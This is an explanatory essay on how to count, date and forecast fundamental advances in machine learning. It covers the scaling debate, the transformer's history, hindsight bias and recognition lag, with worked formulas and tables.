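# Measuring and Forecasting How Often Fundamental Advances in Machine Learning Arrive

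## What the question is and why people ask it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most work in the field refines existing methods. Occasionally someone finds a fundamental advance, a new idea or method that changes the way much of the field works. The usual examples are deep learning and the transformer. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, took over the field in the early 2010s. The transformer is a network design from 2017 used in nearly all of today's large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

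The rate of fundamental advances matters mostly because people disagree about whether current methods, given more computing power and data, will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. If they will, a forecaster can extrapolate current trends and pay little attention to new ideas. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has yet made to work, the date depends on how long that idea takes to appear.

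### The dispute over a new paradigm

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images who now chairs AMI Labs, is the best-known advocate of the view that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence. Brown University (2026) quotes him calling the industry's bet that they will "complete BS". IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that in Seoul in October 2026 he predicted the next breakthrough would come from "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere. He grants that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable.

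LeCun also makes a numerical argument, reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Developers train a large model on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At three bytes each, that comes to between 60 and 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100, and it is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes. A small child has therefore taken in as much raw data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from text. The calculation shows that text is a limited source, but it doesn't show how much of the visual data a learner needs, since one second of seeing is mostly like the next and people blind from birth manage without any of it. Many current models also train on images, so an argument against training on text alone does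 not apply to all of them.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants a different remedy. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) reject the "scaling is all you need" hypothesis and favour systems that combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit symbols and rules of logic. Marcus kept to this position in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with Anthropic's model Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) replied that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that it relied on Lean, a symbolic program that checks every step of a proof, and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. He doubts that the success will carry over to medicine and business, which have nothing comparable.

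Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took the other side in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei has held since 2017 that clever new methods matter little compared with a few basic inputs, chiefly computing power and broad data. He thinks the existing paradigm "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. Patel objected that a human video editor gets better over six months on the job, while a model does not. Amodei answered that a model can already read a million tokens at once and adapt to what they contain, which he compared to days or weeks of human learning. He added that developers have a good chance of solving longer-term learning within a year or two. He was less sure about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific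 discovery. Marcus's doubt about the Riemann proof also concerns this kind of task. Amodei and Marcus disagree about how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to verify, and Amodei says that his company already sees it carrying over.

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, goes further than Amodei. In The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*, he calls the question "definitively answered" in favour of the GPT line of models. Recent progress gives him some support. AI agents for programming improved abruptly in late 2025, and Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, could not trace the jump to progress on any of the supposed blockers, such as continual learning (going on learning after release) or world models. His best explanation was that more data, computing power and reinforcement learning had worked again. But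 software can check programming answers automatically, and Wiblin warns against assuming the same progress in messier work.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, takes a position between the camps. He told Big Technology that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", perhaps in continual learning, memory or long-term planning, and that if pushed he would say it does. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he also cut his estimate of the time to AGI from three to five years to two to three. Anyone who holds both opinions expects the missing advances to arrive and be ready for use within about three years, which is a claim about the rate of advances, though Hassabis does not put it that way.

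Critics of scaling disagree about what is missing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* lists world models, pure reinforcement learning and neurosymbolic AI as the main alternatives. LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, according to Scientific American, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks that adding a symbolic element is "probably a mistake". This disagreement complicates any forecast, because the wait is shorter if any one of several advances would be enough than if only a particular one will do. The arrival rate for advances in general is at best an upper bound on the rate for the one needed for AGI.

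### Training and the sources of progress

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random. In the first stage, pre-training, a computer runs a passage of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

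Developers can make progress in three ways. They can use more compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training. They can collect more or better data. They can also improve the algorithms, meaning the design of the network, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and the rule for adjusting the weights. Scaling means increasing compute and data while leaving the algorithms mostly unchanged.

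The division between algorithms and scale is not clean. Amodei's own list of seven things that matter includes compute, data and training time, but also a suitable training objective and techniques that keep the numbers stable as a model grows, which are algorithms. The transformer owed much of its success to letting developers use far more compute at once than earlier designs for language did. When a new method helps only at large scale, it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the idea and how much from the hardware.

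### Paradigms and citations

The word "paradigm" comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) for an achievement that a scientific community takes as its model, and for the assumptions and standards that come with it. Most research under a paradigm is "normal science", in which scientists solve the puzzles it raises. As results that do not fit the paradigm accumulate, scientists lose confidence in it and may eventually adopt a rival. Kuhn thought that supporters of the old and new paradigms partly talk past each other, because they disagree about which problems are worth solving.

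People in AI use "paradigm" more loosely than Kuhn did. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, lists technological paradigm shifts as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with scaling, better coordination of AI agents and AI that improves itself. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander asks how new the new paradigm would have to be. On his reading, LeCun expects AGI to come from within deep learning but outside LLMs, while Marcus expects it to come from deep learning plus something else. A world model that was still a deep neural network would replace much less than Kuhn's revolutions did. "Fundamental advance" is the safer term because it does not require overthrowing anyone's standards.

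Because paradigms are hard to observe, researchers who want to measure advances often use citations instead. They take a citation as a sign that the later authors used the earlier work, so they treat a paper with many citations as influential. This inference is imprecise because authors also cite papers to criticise them, out of courtesy, or because everyone tests on the same dataset. Methods that companies keep secret collect no citations, which is a problem in a field where companies do much of the leading work. Some measures use the pattern of citations instead of the total. The disruption index, for example, depends on whether later papers cite a work without also citing the works it drew on.

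### How many, how large and how soon

Arguments about the pace of AI often run together the number of past advances, their size, and the date of the next one.

The number of fundamental advances depends on what counts as one. Alexander lists six: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and in 2024 the "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Someone else could drop the last two as refinements. The choice also affects the dispute over scaling. Wiblin notes that an index combining 40 benchmarks has risen two to three times faster since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. This is evidence that a new idea can speed up progress if those models count as a fundamental advance, but evidence for scaling if they are merely more reinforcement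 learning.

The size of breakthroughs is a separate question from their frequency. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Forbes that AGI will take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" and that he did not think it needed a big one, as quoted in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. On another occasion he bet that someone would find a new architecture offering as large a gain as the transformer did over its predecessors. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission that AGI depends on such a find. Altman's quoted words do not go that far, since a new architecture can be worth looking for without being necessary. A count that weights every breakthrough equally could not test either of his statements.

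Predicting the timing of the next advance from the number and size of past ones requires an assumption about how advances arrive. Alexander, for example, uses the time since the last advance as a guide to the wait for the next. The date of an advance is also not the date of AGI, because developers need time to recognise a new method and develop it, and the method may turn out to be the wrong one. Forecasters ultimately want an AI timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. In February 2026, Amodei gave two points on his timeline, about 50% within one to three years and 90% within ten. Hassabis gave a window of "two to three years" without a probability, which makes his forecast harder to score afterwards.

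### Exposure

A rate also needs a denominator, called exposure, which could be calendar years, researcher-years or compute. Suppose a field has produced one fundamental advance in the past seven years, while its number of researchers grew steadily from 10,000 to 20,000. Together they put in about 101,000 researcher-years. This history fits three different assumptions about what drives advances. If advances depend on calendar time, the forecast for the next seven years is one more. If they depend on research effort and the field doubles again, the next seven years will contain about 202,000 researcher-years, so the forecast is two, and the field will have repeated the effort behind the last advance after 4.1 years. If each new idea also takes twice as much work as the one before, the growth in researchers cancels out and the forecast returns to one in seven years.

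According to Wiblin, the world's available computing power triples every year. If use had always grown at that pace, each year would account for twice as much computation as all earlier years together. A constant rate of advances per unit of compute would then predict more advances in the next twelve months than in the whole history of the field. Hardly anyone believes that, so compute cannot be the only thing advances depend on.

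A count of researchers misses part of the research effort now that AI does some of the work. Amodei estimated in February 2026 that AI programming tools were speeding up work by 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described drastically faster progress since about the summer and attributed it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If AI helps people find new ideas as well as write code, a rate of advances per researcher from the 2010s will be too low for the late 2020s.

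To forecast fundamental advances in machine learning, a forecaster first has to decide which events count as advances, avoid using hindsight to choose them, and check whether citations can identify them. The forecaster then has to model how advances arrive and how large they are, using rates from other sciences where machine learning has too few events of its own. The last step, which depends on the others, is to convert a rate into the probability of an advance by a given date.

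## Deciding what counts as a fundamental advance and when it happened

People who agree on the facts of machine learning's history can still count different numbers of fundamental advances. They may apply different criteria, treat one development as a single event or as several, or date the same event years apart. Any of these choices can change the estimated arrival rate severalfold.

### Criteria

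One criterion counts a method as a fundamental advance if it drops an assumption that earlier methods shared. This kind of conceptual break is the criterion closest to what people usually mean by a "new paradigm", and a reader can check for it as soon as a paper appears. But almost every idea builds on earlier ones, and competent judges often disagree about whether a method breaks with earlier work or extends it.

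A large measured gain is easier to agree on. Researchers train the old method and the new one and compare how much computation each needs to reach the same performance, and the forecaster sets a threshold, such as a tenfold saving. But some important methods save no computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give the example of instruction tuning, which makes a model more useful by training it to follow instructions but doesn't make pre-training more efficient. They also found that some gains grow with compute, so a method can look unremarkable in a small experiment and matter a great deal later.

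A forecaster can instead count adoption, the share of new systems that use a method. This covers useful methods of every kind, and it fits the idea of an advance as something that changes the way much of the field works. But adoption is slow and can reverse. Backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error, became famous in 1986. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) reports that machine-learning researchers lost interest in it after a rival method, the support vector machine, did better at recognising handwritten digits, which had been a showpiece for backpropagation. A count of adoption during those years could easily have left out backpropagation, which now trains nearly every neural network.

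Expert judgement mostly takes the form of prizes. The Association for Computing Machinery gives its Turing Award for contributions "of lasting and major technical importance", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, and Yoshua Bengio honored with the Turing Award*. Prize committees can weigh things that no single number covers, and they do not choose with a forecast in mind, but their recognition comes late. The 2018 award honoured Hinton, LeCun and Bengio for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks (ACM SIGAI, *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, 2019), 32 years after Hinton's paper on backpropagation. Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* describes a 2008 paper on neural networks for language that specialists first met with scepticism. The paper won a prize for lasting influence ten years later.

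Some forecasters combine a conceptual test with a measured one. The Median Group, a non-profit that researches global catastrophic risks, counts "insights", which it defines as "fundamental advances in our understanding" that improve what AI can do without using more resources (quoted in *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*). This definition would exclude GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, because its new abilities came mostly from its size.

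### A case on which the criteria disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helped turn language models into chatbots. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Scott Alexander's list of landmark discoveries on Astral Codex Ten includes RLHF under 2022.

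RLHF is an obvious choice by adoption, since the developers of all the leading chatbots took up the method or a close relative. It fails on measured gain for the same reason as instruction tuning. It is doubtful on the conceptual test, because researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already published the method in 2017, for simulated robots and Atari games, and the change in 2022 was in how people used it. Prizes usually come too late to settle such a recent case.

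Large efficiency gains can also come from work that hardly anyone would call a conceptual break. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed that the two should instead grow in equal proportion. This correction gave a more accurate value for a known quantity, yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was the second-largest source of efficiency gains among those they could account for.

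### One transformer or several

The count also depends on how finely the counter divides a development. Before 2017 a standard network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. Details from early in a long passage tend to fade. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a translation network that also read word by word. Before producing each new word, their network scored every word of the source sentence for relevance, turned the scores into weights that sum to one, and took a weighted average of the words' representations. The network could then use the whole source sentence for each new word instead of relying on one summary.

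The transformer, which eight researchers published from Google in 2017, keeps attention and drops the word-by-word reading. For each token i the network computes three lists of numbers: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The relevance of token j to token i is

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d,

where d is the length of a key. The network converts these scores into weights, wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), and the output for token i is the weighted sum Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ. During training a computer can do this for all the tokens in a passage at once, while an LSTM has to take them in order.

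The transformer also uses residual connections, which came from image recognition in 2015, and layer normalisation, which dates from 2016. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which keeps very deep networks trainable. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside each layer within a workable range. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published quantitative laws for scaling transformers up. A coarse list of advances has one entry for all this, dated 2017, while a more detailed list has five (attention, residual connections, layer normalisation, the transformer itself and the scaling laws), four of them from the 2010s.

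People who deny that the transformer was a single step point to its ancestry. Even self-attention, which relates the words of a passage to one another, appeared in earlier work. They add that scores on a standard test of text prediction improved at roughly the same pace before and after 2017, and that LSTMs also improved steadily as researchers enlarged them.

On the other side, the transformer's designers removed the LSTM's word-by-word reading all at once. The effect was also much larger than that of later changes. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. They also found that undoing four of the main refinements made since 2017 hardly changed how fast a transformer improves with compute.

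The smooth test scores are weaker evidence against a large advance than they look, because the small models of 2017 and 2018 would have shown little of the transformer's advantage if that advantage grows with compute. But the efficiency experiments do not show that the transformer was one idea. They compare the complete transformer with a plain LSTM, so they do not measure how much of the gain an LSTM with attention would already have had.

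Whether to count the transformer as one advance or several depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. A forecaster who wants to know when the next advance that large will come should count it once, because none of its parts had an effect of that size on its own. Counting the parts separately is better for predicting how often researchers find a component worth keeping. But using that rate to predict the next advance as large as the transformer will put it far too soon.

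### Four dates for the same advance

The transformer has at least four defensible dates. The first idea behind it, attention, goes back to 2014, and the transformer itself was published in 2017. *The history of AI* (Mucci, Finio and Downie, 2024) offers both the first GPT model in 2018 and GPT-3 in 2020 as candidates for its demonstration at scale. Alexander dates its commercial use to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, as the first commercial success built on a transformer, although Google had put a transformer called BERT into its search engine in 2019.

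The date chosen for the last advance directly affects forecasts. Alexander's rule of thumb is that the wait for the next advance will match the time since the last one. In December 2026, the rule gives a wait of twelve years counting from attention in 2014, nine from the publication of the transformer paper in 2017, six from GPT-3, and four from ChatGPT.

A single list can also easily mix different kinds of dates. Alexander dates the transformer to the year it was published, but RLHF to the year it reached the public. Both were published in 2017, so using publication dates for both removes the five-year gap between them. His 2024 entry, reasoning models, has the same problem, since researchers at Google had described the benefit of writing out intermediate steps in 2022.

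The possible dates for backpropagation span decades. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), researchers were already discussing the mathematics of reducing error in multi-stage systems in the early 1960s, and the first explicit and efficient version apparently appeared in Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis. Linnainmaa did not mention neural networks. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) adds a more formal treatment by Paul Werbos in 1974 and several reinventions, one as late as 1985, before David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) dates the method to "1970 ± a decade or so". Timelines Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Timeline* places the first financial success of neural networks in the 1990s, when companies used them to recognise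 printed characters and speech.

The date of the first idea is the least stable of the four, because a historian who keeps looking will usually find a precursor. Backpropagation is an application of the chain rule of calculus, which Schmidhuber credits to Leibniz in 1676. The date for deep learning is almost as unstable. Schmidhuber finds deep nonlinear networks in 1965. *Design of Artificial Intelligence Agents for Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) dates a breakthrough to 2006, when Hinton and two colleagues trained a deep network one layer at a time. Alexander says 2010, which is only four years later but in a different decade.

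Publication is the best date to use for counting advances, because anyone can check it and it does not depend on how long developers took to build on the idea. The delay before practical use is a separate quantity, and past delays may be a poor guide to future ones. Alexander argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that a laboratory could now give a promising new method large amounts of compute almost immediately.

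### How far real lists differ

The work recognised by the 2018 Turing Award gives a short list of five advances, quite unlike Alexander's. Carnegie Mellon University's account of the award credits Hinton with backpropagation, Boltzmann machines (an early network that could learn its own internal representations) and improvements to convolutional networks that halved the error rate in object recognition. BloombergQuint's *Three ‘Godfathers of Deep Learning’ Selected for Turing Award* dates the Boltzmann machine to 1983 and the backpropagation paper to 1986; the work on object recognition dates from 2012. LeCun's convolutional networks date from the late 1980s, and he told Facebook AI that Bengio began modelling language with neural networks in the mid to late 1990s.

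The table gives the number of advances per decade on this list and on Alexander's, once with his dates and once with publication dates for the last four entries (2006 for deep learning).

| List | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s | 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, his dates | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Alexander, publication dates | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
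| 2018 Turing Award | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |

The prize list has more advances from the 1980s than from any other decade, while Alexander's list has none and omits backpropagation. The two lists overlap only in the rise of deep learning around 2010. Advances also appear to come faster over time if we use Alexander's own dates, with two in the first six and a half years of the 2020s. Most of that acceleration disappears if we use publication dates instead.

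Schmidhuber's timeline has at least fourteen entries for the years from 1962 to 2013, or about 2.7 per decade. For the same years, the prize list has five, or about one per decade, and Alexander's list has two, or about 0.4 per decade. The highest rate is seven times the lowest, though all three lists cover roughly the same history.

Longer lists do not always give higher rates, because they tend to start earlier. *More Insight Timelines* notes that the Median Group's list, which is meant to include all the insights that current AI required, goes back to Han Dynasty China. The Han Dynasty ended in the year 220, so the list covers at least 1,800 years. Alexander's six advances since 1950 average 0.8 per decade, and the Median Group's list would need about 140 entries to match that rate. Globaïa's AI timeline starts even earlier, with entries for Aristotle's logic and a self-regulating water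 clock from 250 BC. An average over so many centuries is not much use for the 2020s, when far more people are looking for new ideas than at any earlier time.

The starting date matters for short lists too. Alexander's rate since January 2010 is 2.4 per decade, three times the rate since 1950. If the count begins a year later and misses deep learning, the rate drops to 1.9. Forecasters often start counting at a famous advance, which adds one event before any time has passed.

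### A coding rule

A forecaster can avoid much of this by fixing every choice before counting, which also leaves less room for hindsight. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) offers a model from mathematics. It counts solutions to problems on lists that mathematicians had already drawn up, such as Hilbert's, Smale's and Ben Green's. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found three that people had solved with AI in 2026 as of August, which it considers weak evidence of acceleration. The much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős contains more events, but METR found it hard to establish how fast mathematicians used to solve them. Even with ready-made lists, a forecaster has to decide what counts as one event, since one of METR's three solutions covers only half of a problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on several of the lists, so a careless forecaster would count a proof of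 it more than once.

Machine learning has no such lists of agreed problems, so the rule itself must determine more of what counts as an advance. The following version relies on adoption, because adoption covers methods that improve usefulness as well as those that save compute.

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Developers adopt the method in place of what they used before |
| Threshold | Most new leading systems in at least two subfields, such as vision and language, use it within five years of publication |
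| Grain | One entry per complete method; a component gets its own entry only if it met the threshold before the larger method appeared |
| Date | The first public paper on the method in the form that spread |
| Opening date | 1 January 1980, wherever the nearest advance falls |
| Closing date | Five years before the day of the count, so that every method has had the same time to spread |

A count made in December 2026 would therefore include only advances published by December 2021. The transformer qualifies and dates to 2017. Deep learning also qualifies, and 2012 is a better date for it than 2006 because researchers soon abandoned the layer-by-layer training of 2006. Attention probably doesn't count as a separate advance, since before 2017 it had spread mainly in machine translation. RLHF doesn't meet the threshold because ChatGPT was released months after RLHF's five-year period ended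 in mid-2022. Reasoning models are excluded because they appeared after December 2021.

Backpropagation also fails the rule, because most of the leading systems of 1991 did not use neural networks. This is a serious fault, and a longer adoption window would only replace it with another. A thirty-year window would probably include backpropagation, but the list would then have to end in 1996, which would exclude deep learning and the transformer.

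The rule leaves two advances in 42 years, or about 0.5 per decade. Two people should apply the rule separately, record where they disagree, and then repeat the count, changing one choice at a time. With so few advances, a disagreement over a single method can raise or lower the rate by half.

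## Hindsight in lists of breakthroughs

A coding rule reduces the influence of hindsight but does not remove it, because whoever writes the rule already knows which methods succeeded. Even calling the rule above faulty for leaving out backpropagation relies on hindsight. In the late 1990s, when neural networks were out of favour, many researchers would have thought the omission correct.

Hindsight can cause four errors in a list of breakthroughs, each of which distorts forecasts differently. Knowing how a method turned out makes its success look more predictable than it was. Survivorship bias leaves out ideas that once looked just as promising but failed, which makes today's promising ideas look more likely to succeed than they are. Recognition lag, the time it takes for an advance to be generally accepted as one, keeps recent advances off the list and makes the field seem to be slowing down.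 If the threshold for counting as a breakthrough falls over time, the field seems to be speeding up, because the list includes recent advances that would once have been too small to count.

### Knowing the outcome

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing an outcome in three experiments in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes the first. Students read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and saw a list of four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing more. Four other groups each read an extra sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had happened, so three of these groups read something false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome.

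Fischhoff made 24 comparisons across four events and several samples of students. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher average probability than students who did not know the outcome, and the average increase was 10.8 percentage points. In one sample, students who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Students also differed in which facts they thought mattered, depending on the outcome they had read. A remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed much more important to those who believed the British had won than to those who believed the Gurkhas had.

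Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. The increase was still 9.2 points. In the third experiment, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and reading an outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly lower than 10.8. A historian trying to work out how promising neural networks looked in 1990 faces much the same task as these students.

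Later studies mostly support the effect but suggest it is modest. Psychologists often express such effects as d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a d of 0.60. The other two attempts failed. One of them, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled d of only 0.12 across all comparisons. The two failures may not be independent, since both studies added a test for depressive symptoms and the published statements of their results are nearly identical.

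Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, fall between these figures. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) found a correlation of 0.17 across 122 studies, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found a d of 0.39 across 95 studies, with smaller effects for real events than for general-knowledge questions. At a d of 0.39, a person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a person who doesn't in about 61% of pairs, against 50% if knowledge made no difference. The bias also affects judgements about science. Chen and colleagues repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff on how people judge research findings and got a d of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

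Fischhoff grants that a judge can learn something from an outcome about the forces at work, and the transformer's success is good evidence that it was an important idea. Counting fundamental advances requires such evidence, but it is a mistake to use it to decide how predictable an advance was. A forecaster who now thinks the transformer was bound to follow from attention will expect to see the next advance coming, and will probably give too narrow a range of dates for it.

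### Ideas that looked as good and failed

Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "thrusting into the background" the forces that lost. Machine learning has many ideas that lost, including capsule networks. A capsule is a group of neurons that together represent an object or part of one, including its position and angle. In 2017, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, published both the transformer paper and a paper on capsule networks co-written by Geoffrey Hinton, who was far better known than anyone on the transformer team. Capsules did well at separating overlapping handwritten digits. Few developers use them today, but a careful observer in December 2017 could have listed them as the breakthrough of the year.

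A list of breakthroughs that leaves out failed ideas such as capsule networks can still count the successes correctly, but it can't show how likely a current candidate, such as LeCun's world models, is to succeed. Suppose that all five advances on a list began as bold ideas with strong early results and a famous supporter. If fifty failed ideas had the same features, only 5 in 55 such ideas succeeded, or 9%, so having these features would not make a new idea likely to succeed. A forecaster needs the number of failures to calculate this rate, but hardly anyone records it.

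### How long recognition takes

The Nobel Prizes provide the longest record of delays in recognition. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) compared the year of each prize with the year the winners published the discovery.

| Field | Within 10 years (prizes before 1940) | Within 10 years (after 1985) | Over 20 years (before 1940) | Over 20 years (after 1985) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
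| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

Becattini and colleagues take the growing delay as a sign that groundbreaking discoveries are becoming rarer, so committees have to look further back. But the delay could also have grown because discoveries became more common, since a prize can honour at most two a year and the rest would have to queue. Becattini and colleagues reply that some recent discoveries, such as graphene, won quickly, and that if breakthroughs were becoming more common, more of them should have been on the scale of relativity. Yian Yin of Cornell University still thinks a queue is possible, according to Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*. The delay could therefore reflect either a rising or a falling rate of breakthroughs.

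Nobel delays are also an imperfect measure of recognition lag. A field usually accepts a discovery well before the discoverer wins the prize, so the delays overstate the lag. But the committees do not give prizes to the dead, which removes the longest delays from the data. According to *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025), scientists who observed something before anyone understood it waited more than twice as long for the prize as those whose discoveries began with a theoretical prediction. Many deep learning methods worked before anyone could explain them, so one average delay may not suit the whole field.

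Papers can also go almost uncited for decades and then become popular. Researchers call them sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured how strongly a paper fits this description. Let cₜ be its citations in year t after publication and tₘ the year in which they peak. Draw a straight line ℓₜ from the number of citations in the first year to the number at the peak. The "beauty coefficient" adds up how far the paper fell below this line:

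B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), for t from 0 to tₘ.

If a paper receives no citations until year 10, when it receives 20, the line rises by two citations a year and B = 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. If the paper's citations had followed the line, B would be 0.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers and found a continuous range of values, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. A 1906 chemistry paper had the highest B, 11,600, and its citations took off only in 2002. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points, which also took off in 2002, came sixth. It is the origin of principal component analysis, which machine-learning researchers use to reduce data to fewer dimensions. About 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest values received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. An advance that machine learning will later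 adopt may therefore already be in a statistics or physics journal, where someone counting advances in machine learning would not look.

A paper can have few citations while its idea is in wide use. Statisticians used principal component analysis for decades before citations to Pearson's paper took off in 2002. The date when a paper's citations take off is therefore a poor guide to when people recognised its idea.

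### Correcting a count for the delay

A simple correction assumes that the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of L years. This means that an unrecognised advance has the same chance of recognition every year, however long it has already waited. The probability that people have recognised an advance made a years ago is then 1 − exp(−a/L). If advances arrive at a steady rate, the average of this probability over the past T years is the share of them that a list made today would contain:

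share = 1 − (L/T) × (1 − exp(−T/L)).

With a mean delay of ten years, the share for the past five years is 1 − 2 × (1 − exp(−0.5)), or about 21%. The next table shows the same calculation for earlier periods, in a field that really produces ten advances every five years.

| Date of advance | Share recognised today | Number on today's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years ago | 21% | 2.1 |
| 5–10 years ago | 52% | 5.2 |
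| 10–15 years ago | 71% | 7.1 |
| 15–20 years ago | 82% | 8.2 |

The field seems to have slowed by three-quarters, although its rate never changed. To correct the latest count, the forecaster divides it by 0.21, so each recent advance on the list counts as about 4.7. This figure depends heavily on the assumed mean delay, falling to 1.6 if the delay is two years and rising to 8.7 if it is twenty. A count of zero stays at zero after the division, and zero is a likely count in a field with few events. If machine learning has produced three fundamental advances in the past five years and the mean delay is ten years, there is a 49% chance that today's list contains none of them.

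The exponential assumption does not fit the Nobel data well. If 60% of physics prizes come more than 20 years after the discovery, an exponential delay implies that 23% come within ten years, but only 15% do. For medicine it implies 30%, but the actual figure is 9%. The assumption also seems to fail for very long delays. In 2004 Anthony van Raan found that a deeply sleeping paper's chance of awakening falls as a power law with the length of its sleep, as summarised in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015). A power law eventually falls more slowly than an exponential, so the simple correction underestimates the number of very late recognitions.

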